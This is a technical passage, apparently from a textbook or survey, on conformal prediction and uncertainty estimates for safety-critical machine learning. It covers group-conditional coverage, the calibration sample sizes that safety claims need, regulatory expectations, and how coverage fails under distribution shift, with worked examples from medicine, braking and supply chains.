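*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) lets groups overlap by replacing the single threshold with a formula. For the braking estimator, the formula might be 4 m, plus 2 m on wet roads, plus 3 m at night, which gives 9 m on a wet night. The method fits these numbers to the calibration errors with a quantile loss, like the one used to train conformalized quantile regression. At the minimum of this loss, the share of misses in each group is about α. As in full conformal prediction, the new case takes part in the fit, so the software tries possible values for its unknown error and keeps those within the fitted threshold.

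For each group G on the list, coverage satisfies

For a patient, class or other case in group G, the probability that the prediction set C(X) contains the true outcome Y is bounded by 1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)), where n is the number of calibration examples.

The upper limit also requires scores without ties. Its denominator is roughly the number of calibration cases in the group. With five groups and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of cases is therefore between 90% and 95%. With 50 groups, the upper limit passes 100% and no longer rules out sets that are much too large. If the formula has more adjustable numbers than there are calibration cases, it can fit any errors, and every set includes every answer. A randomised version removes the excess and gives exactly 90%, but it makes some sets depend on a random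 draw.

The guarantee covers wet roads and night driving separately, but it doesn't cover wet nights unless the developer adds them as a third group. The developer therefore has to think of the dangerous combinations beforehand.

The same method can maintain coverage when the mix of cases changes, if the change is a reweighting from a family fixed in advance. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing. They reweighted the test data by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. Averaged over 200 random splits, their method had about 90% coverage under every reweighting, while ordinary split conformal prediction had it only across the test data as a whole. A more flexible part of the formula had no 90% guarantee, but the method could estimate where coverage would fall short, and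 its estimates showed a shortfall in communities with older populations.

### How often is a one-label set right?

A 90% guarantee averages over prediction sets of all sizes, including sets that list every label and so always contain the correct one. Single-label sets can therefore be correct less than 90% of the time, so a doctor who sees the set {benign} can't infer from the guarantee that the lesion has a 90% chance of being benign. The invented example below has 1,000 scans and three classes.

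| Labels in the set | Scans | Sets containing the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 415 | 83% |
| 2 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The one-label sets are wrong 17% of the time, and a doctor is most likely to act on these sets without checking further. In general, if a share s of sets have one label, their error rate can be as high as α/s. At α = 0.1, that is 20% if half the sets have one label and 50% if a fifth do. A developer should count the errors among one-label sets on held-out cases and compute an upper bound on their error rate, as for any system that answers some cases and defers the rest.

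Class-wise calibration doesn't remove the problem, because it controls the error rate among patients with the same true class, while the doctor needs the error rate among patients with the same prediction set. These rates can differ greatly when one class is rare.

### Predicting antibiotic resistance

Inda-Díaz, Johnning and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level*, applied class-wise calibration to predictions of antibiotic resistance. Laboratories test a bacterium from a patient's blood against several antibiotics, but often only some of the results are available when treatment has to start. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the missing results from the available ones and the patient's age, sex, country and sampling date. Their data covered 1.63 million bacterial samples from 30 European countries and up to 20 antibiotics.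 They used 70% of the samples for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

Without conformal sets, the network's error rates differed between the two classes. For quinolones, a family of antibiotics, it wrongly called 2.2% of susceptible *E. coli* samples resistant and 19.2% of resistant ones susceptible. The second mistake is more dangerous, because the patient may receive a drug that doesn't work. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each combination of species, drug and label.

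| | *E. coli* | *K. pneumoniae* | *P. aeruginosa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible samples missed, 90% sets | 10.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Resistant samples missed, 90% sets | 9.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Only the correct label, 90% sets | 82% | 89% | 86% |
| Only the correct label, 95% sets | 78% | 89% | 77% |
| Only the correct label, 97.5% sets | 72% | 85% | 63% |

The error rates were very close to their targets, and more laboratory results made the prediction sets more informative. At the 90% confidence level, 76% of the sets for *E. coli* contained only the correct label with four known results, and 89% did with eight.

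A doctor still can't judge from these rates how far to trust a particular set. Only 9% of the *E. coli* samples tested with gentamicin were resistant to it, so 1,000 samples would include 90 resistant and 910 susceptible ones. With 90% coverage in each class, the sets miss about 91 of the susceptible samples and nine of the resistant ones. If none of the sets are empty, all 91 get the set {resistant}, along with at most 81 samples that are resistant, so that set would be right at most 47% of the time. The set {susceptible} would be wrong for nine samples and right for as many as 819. A doctor could therefore rely on {susceptible} much more than on {resistant}.

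The guarantee holds on average over all samples with the same species, drug and true result, although the title refers to confidence "at the patient level". It could fail for one country or age group. The calibration and test samples came from a random split of the same surveillance data, so the theorem predicts the close agreement. A new hospital would be a harder test.

### Comparing sets with four experts

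Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, asked whether the labels in a prediction set are those that experts consider possible. They digitised 301 Pap smears from 294 women in rural Kenya and cut out small image tiles, which experts labelled as negative, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. They trained three networks and applied LAC, APS and RAPS to each, calibrating on 1,441 tiles. The same four experts labelled each of the 438 test tiles, which came from 25 other slides. The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

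| α = 0.05, range over three networks | Coverage of the majority label | Average set size | Same labels as the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 89–93% | 1.6–1.9 | 32–34% |
| APS | 94–96% | 2.1–2.3 | 26–29% |
| RAPS | 97–98% | 2.2–2.5 | 18–27% |

The methods with higher coverage matched the experts less often, because they reached that coverage by adding labels no expert had chosen. Across all four values of α, from 0.05 to 0.2, about a third of the sets matched the experts' labels exactly. At α = 0.05, the number of labels in a set was a better guide than the labels themselves. It matched the number of different expert labels for 58% to 93% of tiles, depending on the method and network.

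Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates how well the sets perform, and that doctors may take every listed label seriously when many are unlikely. The warning is reasonable, but an exact match is a severe test. Conformal prediction was not designed to pass it, because its guarantee concerns one true label, here the experts' majority choice. Four opinions are also a small sample of what experts might say.

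The shortfall in LAC's coverage is more worrying for a safety case. LAC's coverage fell below its target at every α, and at α = 0.2 it covered only 68% to 71% of tiles instead of 80%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the calibration and test tiles were exchangeable, but they probably weren't. High-grade lesions made up 9% of the test tiles but less than 4% of the calibration tiles, and all the test tiles came from 25 slides. With only 52 high-grade calibration tiles, a separate threshold for that class would have been possible at α = 0.05 but imprecise.

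### Is equal coverage fair?

Romano and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a fair system should give every protected group the same coverage, and many researchers have accepted this standard. Its appeal is clear from Vovk's example of a predictor with a 5% error rate overall that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Vovk remarks that both men and women could object to calling its error rate 5%.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argues that equal coverage can make outcomes less fair when a person makes the final choice. A model usually does worse on some groups than on others. Equalising coverage requires enlarging the prediction sets for groups on which the model does worse and shrinking them for groups on which it does better. Earlier trials found that people gain most from small sets, so the groups on which the model already does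 better should benefit more.

Cresswell and colleagues tested this in preregistered randomised trials on three tasks, with paid participants who worked unaided or with one of three kinds of prediction set. For each group of cases, they measured how much the sets raised people's accuracy over working unaided. Disparate impact is the largest difference in this gain between any two groups. If sets raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on one group and 4 on another, the disparate impact would be 6 points. Ordinary conformal sets helped some groups more than others, and sets with equal coverage across groups widened the difference. They therefore recommend aiming for equal average set sizes across groups.

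A tool that helped nobody would have a disparate impact of zero, so a hospital should look at each group's accuracy as well as the differences in gain. Equal set sizes leave the hard group with more sets that omit the true diagnosis, which is dangerous if doctors use the sets to rule out diseases.

Whether equal coverage is the right standard depends on who acts on the prediction set. A braking planner that prepares for every distance in an interval is safe only when the interval contains the true distance, so lower coverage on wet roads means more collisions there. When a doctor picks one label from a set, the doctor's accuracy matters to the patient, and coverage is only a means to it. Requiring equal coverage or equally accurate decisions doesn't fix a model that performs worse for one group. Better training data for that group could both raise its coverage and shrink its sets.

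### Scores and variances have the same limit

Confidence scores and predicted variances don't come with a guarantee for each individual case, though they can seem more specific than a conformal set because the model computes them for one input. Calibration is also only an average, taken over cases with the same score, and a predicted variance may be wrong for any particular input, such as a given road.

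Guarantees for single inputs face the same obstacle whatever the form of the output. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the data, finding the median outcome for a given input is as hard as predicting the next outcome. For the braking estimator, an interval guaranteed to contain the median stopping distance at each exact speed must be about as wide as one for a single future stop, however many stops the engineers have recorded. Engineers can still check scores and variances within any group that has enough labelled cases, and they can use conformal sets to get a guarantee for each group they name in advance.

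## How many labelled cases does a safety claim need?

Each group with its own conformal threshold needs its own calibration cases, and the number depends on how rarely the prediction sets may miss. The threshold is the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among n sorted calibration scores, so it exists only if k is at most n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

This gives 9 cases for 90% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for one miss in a million. The formula also limits the coverage a developer can promise for a small group. A hospital with 50 calibration scans of malignant lesions can promise at most 98% coverage for such lesions, because α can't be below 1/51.

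When the calibration set is the minimum size for the chosen coverage, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one outlier can set the width of every interval. The braking estimator has 19 calibration errors, the minimum for 95% coverage. The largest was 9.2 m, so the 95% interval around a prediction of 42 m runs from 32.8 to 51.2 m, compared with 36.2 to 47.8 m at 90%. If a faulty sensor produced the 9.2 m error, all the 95% intervals are too wide.

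### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage can differ from the average that the conformal theorem promises. To see by how much, replace each score by its percentile, meaning the share of future cases with a lower score. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, the calibration percentiles behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A prediction set contains the truth when the new case's score is no higher than the threshold, so coverage equals the threshold's percentile. That is the kth smallest of the n random numbers, which follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is m = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is

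√(m(1 − m) / (n + 2))

Vovk introduced this law in 2012. It holds for any model but requires independent cases, whereas the guarantee on the average requires only exchangeable ones. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution. The distribution's lower tail gives the chance of drawing an unfavourable calibration set. The figures below are for α = 0.1.

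| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th score | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Below 0.01% |

About one in 18 developers with 100 calibration cases therefore gets coverage below 85%, and can't tell this from the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. About 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

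That advice suits a 90% target but not a much stricter one. At α = 0.001, a thousand cases are barely enough to give a finite threshold, and the standard deviation of the miss rate is about as large as its mean. There is a 5% chance that the sets miss at least three times as often as the developer intended.

### Coverage with a stated confidence

A developer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher-ranked score as the threshold. Coverage falls below 1 − α only if at least k of the n calibration percentiles are below 1 − α. The number below that level has a binomial distribution, so the developer takes the smallest k for which

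P(B ≥ k) ≤ δ, where B ~ Binomial(n, 1 − α)

Raising the threshold can ensure that coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With 100 cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 91st score to the 96th, and average coverage rises to 95%. With 1,000 cases, it moves only from the 901st to the 916th, and average coverage is 91.5%. A larger calibration set therefore gives the same confidence with much less coverage above the 90% target.

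With very few cases, even the largest score isn't high enough. The probability that all n percentiles are below 1 − α is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ. As the table shows, 95% confidence requires roughly three times as many cases as the average guarantee.

| Coverage | Fewest cases, on average | Fewest cases, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
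| 99.9999% | 999,999 | About 3 million |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) argues for a guarantee about the single predictor that an engineer will use. In its aircraft design example, a model predicts the probability of failure under stress, and engineers want to know the model's error in each region of the aircraft. The data are expensive and some regions have very few cases, so coverage in those regions can be far from its average. The paper's guarantee approaches the standard one as the calibration set grows.

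*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) points out that two sets of thresholds with similar coverage can differ in ways a hospital will notice, such as how often they give a single label, how often they defer, and how often the single label is wrong. It recommends fixing the thresholds first, with a correction like the one described above, then counting these outcomes on a separate audit set. If 8 of 500 audit scans get a wrong single label, an exact binomial bound puts the true rate of such errors below 2.9% with 95% confidence. The developer must choose the thresholds and the rate to measure before the audit, so the audit requires scans beyond those used for calibration.

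### The rule of three

If a system passes N independent trials without a failure, the largest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. This is the same binomial bound that a developer can use for a score threshold, with zero errors. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is

p ≈ 3/N

Three thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A single failure in those trials raises the bound to 0.16%, and the developer would then need about 4,740 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. At 99% confidence, a bound of 0.1% requires about 4,600 trials without a failure.

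The trials have to be independent, and many datasets contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Three thousand video frames from one drive share the same road, weather and brakes, so they may be worth little more than one trial. Robots on the same mission react to one another, so their errors are also dependent. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) therefore combine the errors of each class of robot into one score per mission and count missions. They can also allow for some failures within a mission, for instance by requiring that at least four of five robots track a target accurately. A hospital could similarly count patients instead of scans, using the largest error among a patient's scans as the score.

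### The failure rates in safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). For protective functions that operate at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level limits dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show with 95% confidence that a function meets either kind of limit.

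| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Labelled data can realistically support the first three per-demand limits, but mostly not the hourly ones. Aviation is stricter still. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that limit with data would take about three billion failure-free hours, equivalent to 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for about 340 years.

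An engineer also has to convert the miss rate per prediction to a rate per hour before comparing it with these limits. A camera system that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one prediction set in a million misses, the system has a miss every 28 hours on average.

Engineers have never demonstrated such rates for ordinary software by testing. The numerical limits apply mainly to hardware that fails at random. For software, the standards rely on a disciplined development process in which engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. That process works less well for a neural network because its behaviour comes from data. A safety claim for a network therefore has to rely more on statistical evidence, although that evidence can't show by itself that the network meets the strictest limits.

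### From a miss to an accident

A prediction set can miss the true value without causing harm. If a car stops in less distance than the interval predicted, the miss is harmless. If it needs more, the planner may have left extra room, or a separate emergency system may intervene. A safety argument for the whole system can multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm. Here is an invented example for the braking estimator.

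| Step | Rate |
|---|---|
| An emergency stop is necessary | 1 per 100 hours |
| The car needs more distance than the interval allows | 1 in 1,000 emergency stops |
| The planner's extra room is too small | 1 in 10 of those misses |
| The backup system fails to prevent a collision | 1 in 100 of the remaining cases |

The product is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million hours without a collision. Demonstrating the three probabilities separately would take about 3,000 emergency stops without a miss, 30 misses in which the extra room was enough, and 300 successful trials of the backup. Misses are rare, so engineers would probably have to provoke them on a test track, and those misses may not resemble the ones on real roads. If each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are right could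 be as low as 85%. An overall confidence of 95% therefore requires higher confidence in each bound and about a third more trials.

The most serious weakness is that each probability has to hold for the cases left over from the previous step. Suppose most misses happen on ice, where the backup system also fails half the time. The last factor is then about 1/2 instead of 1/100, and the collision rate is about 50 times higher. A trial of the backup on dry roads would not reveal this. For the same reason, the one-in-1,000 miss rate has to hold among emergency stops. Average coverage over all stops is weak evidence of this, because most stops are gentle.

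### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. It does not specify a method for quantifying uncertainty.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives more detailed guidance in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), which lists questions that a regulator might ask an applicant. These include whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, how it connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect falling performance or changes in the data. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. For example, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks everything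 it produces. The paper does not name an uncertainty method either.

In its Concept Paper Issue 2, from March 2024, EASA expects applicants to write safety requirements for the machine learning component, covering performance, reliability and resilience. They should also specify how the system will monitor its operating conditions and detect inputs outside the distribution of its data. Training, validation and testing each need a separate and independent dataset, though EASA accepts some overlap between the test data and the others for less critical applications. Uncertainty estimates could help with several of these requirements, such as detecting unusual inputs, but a developer would still have to show that the estimates work in the intended conditions.

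These rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, it opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of the Concept Paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

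For road vehicles, the 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour that results from inadequate outputs of an AI component. Whether a miss causes an accident depends on how the whole vehicle behaves. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators. One is that training and test data should be independent, with attention to shared patients, sites and data collection methods. A developer who counts scans from the same patient as separate trials would have trouble meeting this principle.

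### Can a benchmark pick the method?

Small samples also make it hard to tell which uncertainty method is best. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets. The methods were a single network that predicts a mean and a variance, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG, conformal prediction and Bayes by Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for every weight. At each training size from 30 to 500 cases, the researchers drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each set, and tested all the trained models on the same held-out cases. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

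They used these results to calculate the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble. Two of the datasets were too small for the largest training sizes.

| Dataset | 30 cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
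| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the building data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training cases and almost certainly worse with 200. On the synthetic data, dropout went from worse to better between 30 and 50 cases. Ensembles led throughout on the yacht data, and dropout led throughout on the robot arm data. On the concrete data, 200 cases were not enough to tell which method was better.

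A method with a probability of 1.00 of being better can still lose individual comparisons. With 50 synthetic cases, the average scores were 0.192 for dropout and 0.206 for ensembles, where lower is better, but each method's score varied between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Zhan and colleagues estimate that dropout would score better in only 72% of new experiments. A developer who trained each method once on 50 cases would therefore choose the worse one about 28% of the time.

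The rankings also depend on how the networks were trained. On the synthetic data, the single network's predicted variance collapsed, and its 90% intervals contained almost none of the outcomes. The ensemble's 90% intervals contained only 56% to 60% of outcomes at every training size, probably because its members' variances had collapsed too. Fitting the variances to held-out errors might have changed the rankings.

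On the concrete data, the average coverage of the conformal intervals fell from 93% with 30 training cases to 59% with 500, against a target of 90%. Zhan and colleagues set aside a fifth of each training set for calibration, which is 100 cases at the largest size. The Beta law gives a standard deviation of only 3 points for the coverage from a single calibration set of that size, so chance can't account for an average of 59% over 50 draws. They give no cause. The fixed test cases may have differed systematically from the rest, in which case more training data would have narrowed the intervals without much improving the predictions for those test cases. The smallest training size left only six calibration cases, fewer than the nine that a 90% guarantee needs. With six, the highest average coverage that finite intervals can be guaranteed to have is 6/7, or about 86%.

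A hospital with 200 labelled scans therefore can't rely on a benchmark that used 50,000 photographs to choose a method, or even on one that used 200 cases of something else. It can compare the methods on many random subsets of its own data. If the ranking keeps changing, the difference in scores is no reason to prefer either method, and the hospital can decide by cost or by the kind of guarantee it needs. But the subsets will overlap, so their results will vary less than results from new data would. The study has the same limitation, because it drew each training set of 500 concrete samples from the same pool of 721.

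## What happens when deployment data differ from the calibration data?

The sample sizes in the previous section are enough only if the calibration cases come from the same source as the cases in use. If they don't, collecting more calibration cases from that source won't help, because even a million stops on dry roads would be poor evidence about stopping on snow. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. Most shifts are accidental, as when a hospital replaces its scanner, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately.

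### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the outcomes for any given input stay the same. A model that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, mass and measured road friction undergoes a covariate shift when the owner moves to a rainier region. In a label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same, as when a model that reads scans is moved from a cancer centre to a screening programme. In a concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes. Worn brakes cause one in the stopping-distance model because they lengthen the stopping distance at the same speed, mass and friction. The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs are recorded. If the car had no friction sensor, more rain would cause a concept shift, because the typical stopping distance at a given speed would change.

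A covariate shift can make scores miscalibrated if they were calibrated only on average. In the earlier example of two scanners, every scan got a score of 0.67 for "benign", and that label was correct for 86% of the new scanner's images and 48% of the old one's. If another hospital takes 90% of its scans with the old type, the label is correct for only 52% of them, but the score is still 0.67. Coverage can fall for the same reason. If a group with 45% coverage grows from a tenth of patients to half, and everyone else has 95%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

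The effect of a label shift follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 20% of lesions at the cancer centre are malignant, and the model correctly gives one lesion there a 0.5 probability of malignancy. Its odds are 1 to 1, four times the centre's base odds of 1 to 4. In a screening programme where 2% of lesions are malignant, the same scan has odds of 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 0.075. Unless the model is adjusted for the new base rate, it still reports 0.5.

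| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores fail if accuracy differs among inputs with the same score | Scores keep the old base rates | Scores reflect the old link |
| Dropout and ensembles | Disagreement often rises, but not by a reliable amount | All members keep the old base rates | Disagreement need not change if the inputs look the same |
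| Heteroscedastic regression | Mean and variance become extrapolations on unfamiliar inputs | Mean leans towards values that used to be common | Variance leaves out the new error |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeability fails | Exchangeability fails | Exchangeability fails |

Conformal sets can keep their coverage in some of these cases. If coverage was 90% for every input, it stays at 90% when the mix of inputs changes. If each class has its own threshold and the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed, coverage remains at least 90% in every class, and therefore in any mixture of classes.

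### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained networks on clean photographs, then tested the networks on copies with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They fitted the temperatures for temperature scaling on clean images and used ensembles of ten networks. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. The table gives the expected calibration error at the quartiles of the shifted datasets.

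| Data | Quartile | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| | Upper | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| | Upper | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

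Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beat the ensemble at the lower quartile but did much worse at the upper quartile. This would happen if heavier corruption makes a network more overconfident, because a temperature fitted on clean images would then be too low. On the advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than leaving the scores unchanged.

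Ensembles performed best on heavily corrupted images, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in the single networks did not improve them at medium or high levels of corruption. This suggests that extra capacity, the simple explanation Beluch and colleagues gave, is not the main reason for the ensembles' advantage.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because the image networks were ResNets of 20 and 50 layers, and synthetic blur only crudely approximates the change in data at a new hospital. Some newer networks are underconfident on clean images and need a temperature below 1. If corruption makes such a network overconfident, the temperature fitted on clean images would make it more overconfident.

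### Why disagreement often grows, and why it need not

Ensemble members make similar predictions near the training data because they were all fitted to the same examples. Far from those examples, their predictions can diverge. Suppose several braking-distance estimators are straight lines fitted to stops at 40 to 80 km/h. They all predict the same distance at 60 km/h, but their slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 m per km/h. The standard deviation of their predictions is then 0.4 m at 80 km/h and 1.6 m at 140 km/h.

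The disagreement between members has quadrupled, which is a useful warning, but it is far smaller than the error. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car that needs 30 m to stop at 80 km/h needs about 92 m at 140 km/h. The best straight line through the training range predicts 62 m. All the members are about 30 m short because they all fit a straight line to a curve. ReLU networks also become linear far from their training data, though different members may have very different slopes.

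McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, its cool counterpart, up to 24 months ahead. Using climate simulations that ran from 1850 to 2100, they trained one ensemble on the years up to 1949, another on those up to 2024, and a third on those up to 2098. They subtracted the average effect of global warming from the inputs, so the shift was mainly in how ocean temperatures, ocean heat and winds vary around that average.

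Forecasts began to deteriorate in the early to middle 21st century, and disagreement among ensemble members rose from about 2040. Both changes were larger for the two ensembles that had not been trained on the later climate. However, the members' average noise estimate fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, even though those forecasts had become worse. A user who saw only the predicted noise would have thought the forecasts were getting more certain.

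Disagreement did not show how large the errors would be, however. It rose by similar amounts whatever the state of the Pacific, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña. The formula for the Brier score explains why. If member i gives an event probability p_i, the average is p̄, and y is 1 or 0, then

average of (p_i − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (p_i − p̄)²

The last term, the disagreement, equals the reduction in squared error from averaging the members' predictions. The error of the average is a separate term. Suppose one network gives a lesion a 0.2 chance of malignancy and another gives it 0.4. Their disagreement is 0.01 whether the lesion is benign or malignant, but the squared error of their average is 0.09 if it is benign and 0.49 if it is malignant.

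McAfee and Barnes also point out that disagreement can't detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. When brakes wear, the estimator still receives the same speeds and masses, so its members still agree on the stopping distances from before the wear.

### Kidney patients at another hospital

Conformal prediction sets can lose most of their coverage when deployment data differ from the calibration data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease using records of 400 patients from a hospital in India, calibrated 90% prediction sets on 60 of those patients, and tested on another 61. Coverage was 80–98%, and all five models separated the two classes perfectly (AUROC 1.00). On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage fell to 21–25% and AUROC to 0.48–0.58, which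 is close to guessing.

The Boston data were a public demonstration sample, and Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test, not a formal external validation. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 input features, so he filled them with typical values from the Indian training data. The share of patients with the disease was 62.5% in India and 23.7% in Boston. The definition of the disease may also have differed, since the Indian records contained diagnoses while the Boston labels came from a formula for kidney function.

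The difference in prevalence can't by itself explain the large drop in coverage. Naive Bayes gave each of the 61 Indian test patients a single label and was wrong about only one, who had the disease. If only the class frequencies had changed, its coverage in Boston would have been about 99%, but it was 24.7%. Logistic regression also gave each Boston patient a single label, and its coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share of patients with the disease, as would happen if it labelled everyone as diseased. The imputed features may have caused this, or the two hospitals may have recorded some measurements differently. With 97 patients and so many changes at once, the study is weak evidence about how much coverage a typical hospital would lose. It does show that a model and its calibrated prediction sets can perform excellently at one site and be useless at another.

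### One pandemic, eight different outcomes

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight prediction tasks from one supply-chain database. Lee trained boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated prediction sets to 90% coverage on records from February to July 2020, and tested on later records. Each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples can't explain the results. The coverage figures are averages over 50 training runs. The last column gives the most important input's share of the model's total reliance on its inputs, as measured by SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features.

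| Task | Coverage before | Coverage after | Drop in points | Top feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms, item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Delivery terms, order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 24% |
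| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

Standard shift detectors did not distinguish the worst tasks from the best. One trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on all eight tasks. The detectors' readings had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. This isn't surprising, because such detectors compare inputs and don't measure whether the model depends on the ones that changed. On at least two of the three worst tasks, the most important feature was a sales document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. The prediction sets for the worst tasks got smaller as coverage fell sharply, so anyone monitoring only set sizes would have seen no warning.

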